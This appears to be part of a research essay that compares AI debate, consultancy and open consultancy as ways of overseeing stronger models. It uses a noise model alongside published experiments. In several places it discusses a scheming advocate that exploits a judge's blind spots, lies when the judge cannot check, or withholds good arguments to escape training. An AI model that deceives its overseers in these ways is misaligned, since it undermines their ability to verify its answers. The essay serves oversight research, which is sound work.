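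How often people changed their first answers is a sharper test of the formula. In debate, people corrected 19 of 54 wrong first answers (35%) and gave up 4 of 38 right ones (11%). If all judges lean equally strongly towards their first answers, the formula reproduces those two rates with x ≈ 0.31 and a prior of about 67%. The same values imply that a single argument should correct 20% of wrong answers and overturn 7% of right ones. In the consultancy group, people changed right and wrong answers about equally often, correcting 16 of 39 wrong ones (41%) and giving up 18 of 41 right ones (44%).

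The samples are small, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has 448 sessions for each protocol and shows the same failure. Among judges who began with at least 70% confidence, debate corrected 33.3% of wrong answers and overturned 13.1% of right ones. Fitted to those rates, the formula predicts about 20% and 9% for consultancy, but the observed rates were 41.9% and 26.7%. The difference between the protocols in wrong answers corrected could be chance, but the difference in right answers overturned is statistically significant.

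So people who hear one advocate change their minds far more than the formula allows. The same experiment shows why, because it recorded whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer. When the consultant disagreed, judges switched to the consultant's answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong.

Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. But a judge who gives any weight to their own first answer should side with an opposing consultant less than half the time, averaged over right and wrong consultants, and these judges did so 63% of the time. They were gullible in the sense of the previous section, with a threshold low enough to outweigh their prior.

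The results support the formula's main prediction better than its account of the mechanism. Debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy was 20 points among judges with low initial confidence (76.7% against 56.4%), 10 points at moderate confidence and 7 at strong confidence. The lead shrank as the prior got stronger, as in the table, but stayed larger than the formula predicts for calibrated judges, presumably because judges' gullibility also lowers accuracy in consultancy.

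### Why experiments start at 50/50

Most comparisons of debate with consultancy keep the judge near an even prior by choosing questions the judge cannot answer alone and assigning the consultant's side by coin flip. Michael and colleagues did both, so they found their 10-point advantage for debate under the conditions where, according to the formula, a second argument adds the most.

The coin flip stops a judge from scoring well just by agreeing with a reliable adviser, which would hide what the protocol adds. If the adviser were right 90% of the time and the judge knew which answer it preferred, that record would act like a prior of π = 0.9 on that answer. By the formula, debate's lead at x = 0.5 would then fall from 6.9 points to 0.8, even with the same arguments and the same skill at reading them. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, an experimenter would need about 660 questions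 per protocol to detect the larger difference and about 22,000 to detect the smaller one.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Confirmation bias*, where they dropped the coin flip. They recruited 192 people to answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions and could talk to a language model, having learned that it was right most of the time. The model's answer was correct on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model.

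Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. But these participants moved less towards the model's answer, and they were clearly more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. That last comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it fits the formula, in which most of the benefit of hearing two arguments comes from the minority of cases where the judge's initial belief is wrong.

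A serious objection to the coin flip is that it makes consultancy too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues, whose own experiments favored debate, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. A person deciding whether to replace an ordinary AI assistant with a debate wants to know how debate compares with an assistant that is usually right, and a 10-point advantage over a consultant whose side is chosen at random doesn't show that.

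Some researchers have responded by strengthening the baseline. Arnesen and colleagues still use a coin flip to assign a single consultant its side, but they also test double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant for each side and neither consultant has seen the other's case. In the noise model this is identical to debate, so it addresses the complaint that the judge hears only one side. It does not reproduce the case where the judge knows which answer a usually reliable model prefers. Kenton and colleagues come closer to that case by also testing consultants that choose their own answer.

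Recchia and colleagues add that a judge who knows the model's real answer, and thinks the model competent, may stop looking for faults. This effect is worth studying, but experiments that choose the consultant's side by coin flip cannot measure how much harm it does, because the side then carries no information.

The coin flip is still the better choice for measuring how much judges learn from the arguments, provided nobody reads the result as the gain over a normal assistant. To measure that gain, an experimenter can let the adviser be right as often as it really is and report the judge's accuracy separately for questions the adviser gets right and wrong, including extra questions it gets wrong so that there are enough to count. If the adviser is right 90% of the time and x = 0.5, the overall difference between debate and consultancy is 0.8 points, and the experimenter would see that the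 judge catches 20% of the adviser's errors with debate and 4% with consultancy.

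## When the advocate chooses which answer to defend

Choosing the consultant's side by coin flip allows a fair comparison with debate, but it doesn't use what the advocate knows about which answer is easier to defend. In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes letting a single trained advocate choose its side and taking that choice as the answer. In his simplest model, the choice is always right, even when the judge is so noisy that debate is barely more accurate than guessing. This result depends on correct answers being easier to defend and on the advocate being unable to predict the judge's noise. Most of the gain has little to do with using one advocate instead of two.

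### How open consultancy works

Roger considers an expert that may be scheming, meaning it secretly works against the user. During training, the expert picks one of the two answers and writes a justification. A less informed judge reads the justification and estimates how likely the chosen answer is to be correct, and that estimate is the expert's reward. After training, the user asks the expert to pick an answer and accepts it, whereas in ordinary consultancy the judge's verdict is the answer.

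Open consultancy therefore stands or falls by its selection accuracy, the share of questions on which the answer the advocate commits to is correct.

Roger defends letting a schemer choose its side on the grounds that training rewards only convincingness. If the best case for the correct answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the incorrect one, an expert that defends the incorrect answer gives up reward, so training pushes it towards the truth whatever its motives. An expert that knows both scores picks the correct answer exactly when that answer has the higher score. Ordinary consultancy needs the same condition just to beat chance. To be right every time, it also needs a judge who knows how convincing a correct answer usually is, which is the threshold problem again.

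If the two scores are tied, a schemer can lie without penalty and be wrong every time, while ordinary consultancy would be right half the time. Roger answers that anyone who knew the scores were tied should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He also points out that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback comes close to open consultancy, because a reward model that gives an explained answer a high score is more or less rating it as convincing. But the score also depends on other things, and reward models may have learned the correct answers to many questions during training, which cannot happen for questions that nobody knows how to check.

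### Why unpredictable noise does no harm

The base case used so far, with σ much larger than ε, comes from Roger's first toy model. He also assumes that the expert cannot predict the noise.

The advocate has to choose a side before it knows how the noise will turn out. It expects a score of +ε if it defends the correct answer and −ε if it defends the incorrect one. The difference, 2ε, does not depend on σ. An advocate that maximizes its expected score therefore defends the correct answer whenever ε is positive, however noisy the judge is. At x = 0.1, where a debate judge is right only 55.6% of the time, selection accuracy is 100%. The result holds even if the noise is correlated between the two scores, because correlation does not change their averages.

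The noise does affect how long the advocate takes to learn which side scores higher. Suppose it starts without knowing this, defends the correct answer on n training questions and the incorrect answer on n similar ones, and then prefers whichever kind has the higher average score. The difference between the two averages has mean 2ε and standard deviation σ·√(2/n), so the advocate ends up preferring correct answers with probability Φ(x·√(2n)). With n = 1, this probability equals the accuracy of a single debate. To reach 99%, the advocate needs about 22 verdicts in total at x = 0.5, about 540 at x = 0.1 and about 54,000 at x = 0.01.

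This calculation also assumes that the advocate makes a real attempt to argue each side. Roger concedes that a model could avoid ever giving good arguments for the answers it dislikes, which would leave training with nothing to reinforce. Debate has the same weakness, because two debaters with opposing rewards might not try to beat each other. Averaging over many verdicts also doesn't help if a model can cause a catastrophe with a few wrong answers before training corrects it.

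### An advocate that can partly predict the judge

An advocate that has seen thousands of verdicts will probably learn some of the judge's quirks. Let q be the share of each score's noise variance that the advocate can predict. Its forecast of the difference between the two scores then has mean 2ε and variance 2qσ². If it defends the answer with the higher forecast score, it picks the correct answer with probability Φ(2ε/(√(2q)·σ)) = Φ(√2·x/√q).

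| Share q of noise variance predicted | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 67.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.25 | 61.1% | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1 (same as debate) | 55.6% | 76.0% | 92.1% |

At q = 1 the advocate knows both scores in advance and picks the answer with the higher score, which is the same choice a debate judge makes after reading both cases. For positive ε, open consultancy therefore never does worse than debate in this model, and its advantage comes entirely from what the advocate does not know about the judge.

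When the judge is very noisy (x = 0.1), most of the advantage disappears if the advocate can predict a tenth of the variance in the judge's noise, which means a correlation of about 0.32 between its forecasts and the noise. More capable advocates presumably predict judges better, so open consultancy should do worse relative to debate as the capability gap grows, even if correct answers stay equally easy to defend.

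In 2024, Roger expected models to be fairly bad at spotting the questions on which the wrong answer would be more convincing. He thought most of consultancy's poor results came from judge noise, which open consultancy should handle well. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with reinforcement learning, would beat both consultancy and debate on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. He gave 50% to a variant in which the expert reasons before choosing on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

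### When the wrong answer is easier to defend

If ε is negative, the same reasoning leads the advocate to the incorrect answer every time. At x = −0.5, where a debate judge is still right 24.0% of the time, selection accuracy is 0% if the advocate cannot predict the noise and 7.9% if it can predict a quarter of the variance. Noise now helps the user because it occasionally makes the correct answer look better.

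Real sets of questions probably contain both kinds. Suppose correct answers are much easier to defend on 60% of questions (x = 1) and slightly harder to defend on the other 40% (x = −0.1). An advocate that can tell the two kinds apart picks the correct answer on 60% of questions. Debate reaches 73.0% accuracy and even ordinary consultancy reaches 68.9%, because their judges do very well on the first kind and only a little worse than chance on the second. The advocate's choice depends only on the sign of ε, so it defends the wrong answer even when the truth is only slightly harder to defend.

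An advocate that cannot tell the two kinds apart would always defend the correct answer, since that scores better on average. So an advocate that understands the judge better can give worse answers.

Having an advocate defend each side of the same question gives a way to estimate ε. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) runs each protocol once with the advocate on each side and takes the difference between the protocol's two scores. The test set has 100 grade-school mathematics problems with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4o-mini is the judge. Because the procedure applies to one-sided argument as well as debate, it could also show whether ε has the same sign in both.

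There is some evidence that ε is positive on average. Kenton and colleagues gave each of five debaters (four models, one of them in two settings) separate skill ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. All five were rated higher when defending the correct answer. Stronger debaters did not show a clearly larger advantage, and there was little trend on tasks without a source text. Roger cites a result from Khan and colleagues (2024) that consultants convinced the judge more often when they were right, even after selecting the most persuasive of several drafts. The gap in success rates shrank as the selection became stricter. Roger expected the gap to grow if measured in log-odds, which he considers the natural unit for the reward.

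But these are averages over many questions, and an advocate that chooses its side question by question does damage on those where the average does not apply.

### A judge who reads only Spanish

In Roger's second toy model, the expert defends its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation that supports the correct answer makes the judge certain of it, while any other quotation leaves the judge at 50/50. The expert does not know that the judge reads only Spanish, so from its point of view the judge occasionally recognizes the truth at random.

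Suppose 10% of texts are in Spanish.

- In debate, the judge is right on all of the readable texts and half of the others, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.
- In consultancy, accuracy is also 55% if the judge rejects an answer whenever it can read the text and still finds no proof. It is 52.5% if the judge guesses in those cases.
- In open consultancy, the correct answer earns an average reward of 0.55, and the incorrect answer earns 0.45 or 0.50, depending on how the judge treats a missing proof. The advocate always defends the correct answer, so selection accuracy is 100%.

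The difference in reward is at most 0.1, but it determines which answer the advocate chooses on every question, including the 90% that the judge doesn't understand at all. The advocate has to be honest every time because it never knows when the judge will be able to check.

That protection disappears if the advocate works out which language the judge reads. Both answers then earn 0.5 on the unreadable texts, so a schemer can lie without losing reward, and selection accuracy falls to 10%. An advocate that breaks ties by flipping a coin would be right 55% of the time. With this kind of judge, an advocate that fully understands the blind spot can therefore do far worse than debate, whereas in the noise model full foresight only lowers accuracy to debate's level.

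### Reasoning before committing to an answer

Roger's third toy model, which has no formula, concerns an advocate that does not yet know the answer but could find it by reasoning step by step in front of the judge. For example, the truth of a mathematical statement might depend on a long computation with an unpredictable result. An advocate with an assigned side has little reason to start computing, because half the time the computation will support the other answer. An advocate that may choose its side can do the computation first and then defend the answer it supports. The judge might even reward this, since starting a computation that could support either answer is a sign of good faith.

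If Roger is right, assigning sides forces some advocates to lie and also hides useful work from the judge. His example is strongest when the advocate has to reason in view of the judge. An advocate with a private scratchpad, like those in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, can do the computation there, but the judge then sees only the argument built on it.

One of the researchers who introduced the consultancy baseline replied that debaters can also reason before they commit, for instance by sampling many chains of reasoning and counting how often each answer appears. Roger agreed that this often works well for the correct answer. But a debater assigned the incorrect answer might search for a long time without finding a chain of reasoning that supports it, and would still have to write an argument backwards from its conclusion.

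### Two changes at once

Open consultancy differs from debate in both the number of advocates and who picks the side. The table separates these two differences, using Roger's noise model at x = 0.5 with an advocate that cannot predict the noise. The figures are judge accuracy when a coin flip assigns the side and selection accuracy when the advocate chooses it.

| | Coin flip assigns the side | Advocate chooses the side |
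|---|---|---|
| One advocate | Consultancy: 69.1% | Open consultancy: 100% |
| Two advocates | Debate: 76.0% | Open debate: 100% |

In open debate, one advocate picks an answer and a second argues against it. The first advocate wins with probability Φ(√2·x), or 76.0% here, if it picks the correct answer, and 24.0% if it picks the incorrect one. So it picks the correct answer for the same reason an open consultant does. Letting the advocate choose adds 30.9 points with one advocate and 24.0 points with two. An opponent adds 6.9 points when sides are assigned and nothing when the advocate chooses.

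The same researcher made this point in reply to *Open consultancy*. In real debate training, the reward for winning would also shape the model's choice of answer, so the model would learn to propose the answer most likely to win and debate it against the runner-up. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with open debate. Roger agreed that debate used as a training signal has the benefits he had claimed for open consultancy.

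A second advocate can still make training faster. Each debate yields a difference between two scores, with mean 2ε and standard deviation √2·σ. At x = 0.1, an advocate needs about 270 debates to identify the better side with 99% probability, compared with about 540 consultancies. The judge reads the same number of arguments in both cases, because each debate contains two. But if the noise in a debate's two arguments has a correlation of 0.5, part of it cancels when the scores are subtracted, and the advocate needs only about 135 debates.

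The two open protocols would also differ if ε had a different sign in each, which is possible if hearing a rival argument changes how convincing the judge finds a case.

One of the two ways Roger suggests of combining the approaches is distilled debate, in which the expert predicts who would win a debate and the user accepts the predicted winner's answer without holding the debate. This removes the noise, as open consultancy does, and the prediction still reflects any mistakes that debaters would expose in each other's arguments. According to a comment in the same discussion, distillation can improve play in chess by reducing an expert's noise. But the user no longer sees a debate that explains the answer, and the expert no longer has a reason to work out the answer in front of the judge.

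He also suggests giving a debate judge an open consultant's reasoning as extra evidence. The judge can then follow how the consultant reached the answer, but more of the noise remains because the judge makes the final decision. Debate about that reasoning may also be less truth-seeking than ordinary debate.

### A test without training

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate using existing transcripts. They first asked the advocate model, Gemini Pro 1.5, to answer each question directly. They had already run consultancies with the consultant assigned to each side, so for open consultancy they kept the ones in which the consultant defended the model's direct answer. For open debate, they reused the ordinary debates and marked the debater defending that answer as the protagonist.

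The model's own answers were correct on 88% of questions about a text the judge could not see, 84% of questions without such a text and 71% of questions involving images. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate than those in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much better at noticing when it was wrong.

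The net effect of these two changes on the judge's accuracy depends on how often the advocate is right. If the advocate is right on 84% of questions, the judge has to gain more than 5 points of accuracy on the advocate's incorrect choices for each point lost on its correct ones to be more accurate overall. At 88% the judge has to gain more than 7 points, and at 71% about 2.5. Open consultancy produced more accurate judges on the kind of question where the advocate was right most often. On the other two kinds, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both protocols, while weaker judges were still more accurate with open consultancy.

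Kenton and colleagues prefer open debate for training because they care most about whether a weak judge notices the stronger model's mistakes. If the judge finds correct and incorrect choices equally convincing, training does not discourage the advocate's mistakes.

This differs from the test needed for Roger's model, because his advocate learns through training to pick whichever answer is more convincing, while Kenton and colleagues' consultant defends the answer it already believed. Selection accuracy in their experiment is the accuracy of Gemini Pro 1.5, so it cannot show whether training for convincingness would make the model more honest or teach it to defend falsehoods that are more convincing than the truth.

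They also suggest letting each debater choose which answer to defend, so the two could agree. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' later experiments had this freedom. They compared debate with open consultancy, which they consider a cleaner baseline because no advocate has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Their critic helped in some pairings, which shows that debate can beat open consultancy when the judge makes the final decision.

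### Who should have the last word

In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger objected that several weak judges would have been more accurate if they had simply trusted the consultant. The researchers checked their code and found that they had mistakenly used the judge model's own answers, instead of the consultant's, to decide which transcripts counted as open consultancy. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant model.

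They still disagreed about what to measure. Roger would measure which answer the trained advocate chooses to defend, while Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's verdict, which is the feedback used in training.

In the noise model the difference is large. Suppose the judge scores an open consultant's case as if a coin flip had assigned its side. At x = 0.5, the consultant's answer is always correct, so a user who trusts the consultant is always right, but the judge accepts the answer only 69.1% of the time. At x = −0.5, the judge rejects 30.9% of the consultant's wrong answers, while the trusting user accepts them all. Trusting the consultant therefore accounts for nearly all of open consultancy's advantage over ordinary consultancy, and also for its danger.

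The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment made the final decision, but they would have been right more often if they had always agreed with the model. In theory, a calibrated judge who knows the advocate's record should never do worse than someone who always agrees with the advocate, but if the advocate is usually right, a single argument adds very little.

Roger describes a different problem, which arises in training. If the judge learns that the advocate is nearly always right, it may give every answer the maximum reward, and training can then no longer change the advocate. He proposes that the judge ignore the fact that the advocate chose its side. To train such a judge, one would take similar questions with known answers, assign the advocate's side at random, and teach the judge to guess whether that side is correct.

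This suggests using the verdict differently at each stage. During training, the judge should assess the argument as if the side had been chosen at random. When someone needs an answer, the advocate's choice of side is additional evidence, and its weight should depend on how often such choices have been right on questions people can check. The researcher who defended the coin flip worried that judges might stop paying attention once a model seemed trustworthy, and suggested concentrating supervision on the cases where it makes mistakes.

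### Whether noise averages out in training

Roger's result depends on the judge's errors cancelling out over many training questions. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how debaters cope with noisy feedback. Its theory covers repeated games with too many moves to list, such as a debate where any sentence is a move. An algorithm that always chooses the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far can perform badly in these games, but adding random noise before choosing the reply makes efficient learning possible.

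In the experiment, GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 easy questions from QuALITY, and the debaters were assigned their sides. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities each debater saw, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. With the added noise, a debater whose answer the judge had given 60% would see a figure below 50% about 31% of the time.

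The judge picked the correct answer more often under all three conditions with added randomness than without it. Only the improvement under the combination was statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test), and it would not be after a correction for three comparisons. Nobody trained the debaters on the verdicts, so the noise affected only what they saw during a debate. At most, the experiment suggests that debaters can tolerate noisy feedback within one debate.

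Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, analyse training directly and reach a much less reassuring conclusion. In each round, a proposer picks an answer to a question and exchanges arguments with a responder. Both then see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. They know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and must learn from the verdicts. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer picks the wrong answer, so the number of mistakes measures selection accuracy.

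Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that debaters can guarantee with a perfectly reliable judge when they cooperate to learn. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are cases in which k corrupted verdicts force any learner to make on the order of k·d mistakes. They also give a randomized strategy that makes at most 16·k·d mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus smaller terms.

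The proof uses a single repeated question and 4d possible arguments. Either the correct answer is "no" and the judge always says no, or the correct answer is "yes" and exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge. The debaters can try two arguments per round. With a reliable judge, they need 2d rounds to try all the arguments, and by alternating their answers they make d mistakes. But if the first k verdicts that should have been "yes" come out as "no", the debaters have to try each argument more than k times before they can rule it out, and they can only guess the answer until they find the right argument.

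With d = 10 and k = 5, this leads the proposer to make about 50 mistakes in 200 rounds, or about 25%, even though the judge is wrong in at most 2.5% of rounds. The judge's few errors cause this many mistakes because they fall on exactly the verdicts that carry information.

This differs from Roger's model, where every verdict carries a little information and errors are equally likely in either direction. Another of Lechner and colleagues' examples is closer to Roger's model. The same answer is correct for every question, and a reliable judge supports it in 75% of debates if the debaters pick their arguments at random. The proposer goes with the majority of past verdicts and makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. Now suppose that a random third of verdicts always goes against the correct answer. The judge then supports it in 2/3 × 75% = 50% of debates, so the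 verdicts contain no information and the proposer continues to be wrong half the time, even with unlimited training.

Random errors would do less harm than these, which all lean the same way. If a random third of the verdicts were coin flips instead, the judge would still support the correct answer in 66.7% of debates, and the same method of proof would guarantee fewer than 19 mistakes on average. Even if 90% of verdicts were coin flips, the judge would support the correct answer in a small majority of debates (52.5%), and the proposer would eventually find it.

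In the noise model, coin-flip errors make the judge noisier but leave the correct answer ahead, while one-sided errors lower ε itself. Learning fails in this example when one-sided errors reach a third of verdicts, the point where the correct answer loses its average advantage. Roger's claim that training averages out noise holds for errors that favor neither answer, but not for a judge who is consistently wrong in the same way or whose rare errors hide the only decisive argument.

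Neither paper compares debate with consultancy. But in Lechner and colleagues' example with 4d arguments, a single advocate could try only one argument per round. By the same reasoning, it would need about twice as many rounds as two debaters to search through the arguments, and would make about twice as many mistakes during the search.

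## What rebuttal adds and when it distracts

So far, an argument has had the same convincingness score whether the judge reads it alone or next to a rival. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive advocates that Roger cites, objected to this assumption in a comment.

### Proofs that √3 is rational and irrational

Khan's example is whether √3 is rational, meaning equal to a fraction of two whole numbers. He says he can write a plausible argument for either answer, and that a non-expert judge would accept whichever one a consultant presented. In a debate, the judge can accept only one.

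A reply might help even a weak judge see that an argument is flawed. Suppose a consultant argues that √3 is rational because the fractions 7/4, 26/15 and 97/56 get closer and closer to it. A judge who has forgotten school mathematics might find this as convincing as the standard proof that √3 is irrational. But an opponent can point out that fractions also get closer and closer to π, so the same argument would make π rational.

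Choosing between two proofs does not by itself make the judge more accurate. If both are equally convincing and comparing them gives the judge no new information, the judge is right half the time under either protocol. Khan's example favors debate only if the comparison, or a reply like the one about π, changes the scores.

Khan also sees no reason to think correct answers are easier to defend when nobody argues back. Where wrong answers are easier to defend, he would rather assign the side at random than let the advocate choose. (His comment has the inequality reversed, but the rest of his sentence only makes sense with this reading.) He expects this problem mainly where the judge lacks expertise. He is less worried about AI control, the study of how to use models that may be working against their users, where the main limit is how much the user has the resources to check.

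Roger conceded much of this. He expects open consultancy to do worse than debate with very capable models, largely because interactions between arguments often matter. But he considers it an empirical question when this starts to matter and for which tasks. He also thinks people should be able to recognize the kinds of questions where the judge has no signal and avoid using open consultancy for them.

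### A reply that changes the scores

The noise model can include Khan's objection if debate has its own signal and noise. Let ε_d and σ_d be the values for one argument in a debate, after any replies, and keep ε and σ for consultancy with an assigned side. Judge accuracy in debate is then Φ(√2·ε_d/σ_d), so debate is more accurate than consultancy when

√2·ε_d/σ_d > ε/σ.

If replies don't change the signal, they can increase the noise in each argument by about 41% (a factor of √2) before debate loses its advantage over consultancy. If they don't change the noise, they can reduce the signal by about 29%. The table shows debate accuracy for a judge with x = 0.5, who is right 69.1% of the time with consultancy.

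| Signal in debate | Same noise | Noise × √2 | Noise × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 63.8% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Unchanged | 76.0% | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| 1.5 times as large | 85.6% | 77.3% | 70.2% |
| Twice as large | 92.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

Replies can affect both quantities. Suppose each debater attacks the other's case, and a successful attack lowers that case's score by σ. If attacks succeed against 60% of wrong cases and 20% of correct ones, accuracy at x = 0.5 rises from 76.0% to 81.7%. If they succeed against half of the wrong cases and half of the correct ones, accuracy falls to 73.5%, which is still better than consultancy.

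Suppose these random attacks lower the score by 2σ. They then double the variance of each score, which multiplies its standard deviation by √2, and accuracy falls to 68.6%. It would be 69.1% if the added noise followed a bell curve. So vigorous replies that have nothing to do with the truth can cancel everything the judge gains from a second argument.

Khan's doubts about one-sided argument suggest a more extreme case, in which the wrong answer is easier to defend without an opponent (ε = −0.2) but the right answer is easier to defend when each side can reply (ε_d = +0.2). If the noise is 1 under both protocols, a judge who trusts the higher score is right 42.1% of the time with consultancy and 61.1% with debate. With ten times the noise, the figures are 49.2% and 51.1%. More noise moves consultancy up towards 50% and debate down towards it, so debate is more accurate at every noise level.

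If correct answers are easier to defend alone but liars are better at replying, consultancy is more accurate than debate at every noise level.

### When a second argument distracts

In a footnote, Roger writes that consultancy can sometimes beat debate, but only if irrelevant information can distract the judge. The ideal judge described earlier would ignore such information.

How much distraction would it take? Suppose the scores stay fixed, but in some share of debates the judge loses the thread and guesses. Debate loses its advantage over consultancy when that share reaches the following level:

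| Signal-to-noise ratio x | Consultancy accuracy | Share of debates with a distracted judge at which debate only ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 26% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 19% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 4% |

Distraction does the most harm to good judges. A judge who is right 97.7% of the time after hearing one argument gains little from a second, so even occasional confusion outweighs the benefit.

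However, Roger's "only" is too strong. Consultancy also beat debate in two earlier examples that involved no irrelevant information, one where ε was negative and one where the judge was underconfident.

### Separating the second argument from the reply

Arnesen and colleagues tested how much of debate's advantage comes from replies. Their advocates were small Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts because the original version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time. The 433 questions came from QuALITY, and the judge could see only the passages that advocates quoted.

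Each advocate gave two speeches, and the judge read them in one of four ways:

- In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the two ratings.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together.
- In debate, each side sees the other's first speech before writing its second.

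Suppose the judge gives the correct answer an 80% chance of being right after hearing its consultant and, in a separate session, gives the wrong answer a 70% chance after hearing the other consultant. Single consultancy produces one correct verdict and one mistake. Ensembled consultancy averages the correct answer's probabilities from the two sessions, 80% and 30%, so the correct answer wins with 55%. Khan had noted that the two sides' probabilities add up to 100% in debate but not in consultancy. Averaging makes them add up to 100% without the judge comparing the two sides.

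Arnesen and colleagues also split the questions by difficulty. They counted a question as easy if their debate model, before it was trained to win, chose to defend the correct answer, which it did for 66% of questions. The last row of the table applies the base-case formula to the accuracy of single consultancy. In the base-case model, the other three protocols are equally accurate.

| | All questions | Easy | Hard |
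|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Base-case prediction for two arguments | 74.6% | 81.3% | 59.4% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points, and double consultancy, which has no replies, beats it by seven. The simple formula predicts the effect of a second argument quite well. It does worse on hard questions, where debate is about six points more accurate than predicted, so something beyond a second independent score seems to help there.

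Whatever debate adds over consultancy probably doesn't come from rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models to give only one speech each, with no chance to respond to each other, and judges were as accurate with these debates as with two-turn ones. They note that Khan's team and Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds.

When each advocate gives only one speech, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the advocates were trained. Yet in the second half of training, every version of the debate model led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Training against a rival seems to have taught the models to write more useful arguments, even without rebuttals.

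Their habits in the two-turn experiment suggest why. During training, debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. Consultants came to quote about 70% less, though this drop was barely significant, and by the end, 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a judge notices unsupported claims more easily when a rival's claims are well supported. In the noise model, this would mean that training with an opponent raises the signal.

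These results do not refute Khan, because the replies may have been poor. In one sample debate about why a family is travelling, each side replies that the other has misinterpreted a character's words, Grampa's in one case and Reba's in the other. Such replies do little to help a judge who has not read the story decide who is right.

Human debaters may use replies better. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two rounds did not help people answer QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues later found that debate did help. Arnesen and colleagues report that Michael's team credited longer debates, the judge's freedom to ask questions, and a larger gap between what the judge and the debaters knew. In the Pashkov debate, the decisive quotation came only after the judge had started leaning the wrong way. But these experiments differed in several ways, so they do not isolate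 the effect of replies.

### One criticism and the speeches after it

More recent experiments with stronger models also found little benefit from long exchanges. In Elasky and colleagues' full debate, the critic reads the proposer's solution and opens by agreeing or disagreeing with it, and then the two exchange two rounds of speeches. In full consultancy, the proposer defends its solution over two rounds without a critic. The opening-only versions drop these speeches, so the judge sees only the solution in consultancy, and the solution plus the critic's opening in debate.

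The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics and scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Task, debater / judge | Solution only | Full consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
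|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
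| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, the critic's opening raises the score by 14 to 19 points, while the later speeches change it by about one point in either direction. Elasky and colleagues report that judges reached the same verdict with and without those speeches in 94–99% of these cases. They conclude that when the goal is a single verdict, asking a critic to check a solution once can substitute for a full debate and uses fewer resources.

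But the critic has already read the solution, so its opening is a reply. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the two sides wrote their first speeches without seeing each other's. The results therefore partly support Khan, since responding to a specific solution can help a great deal, although replying to that response added nothing.

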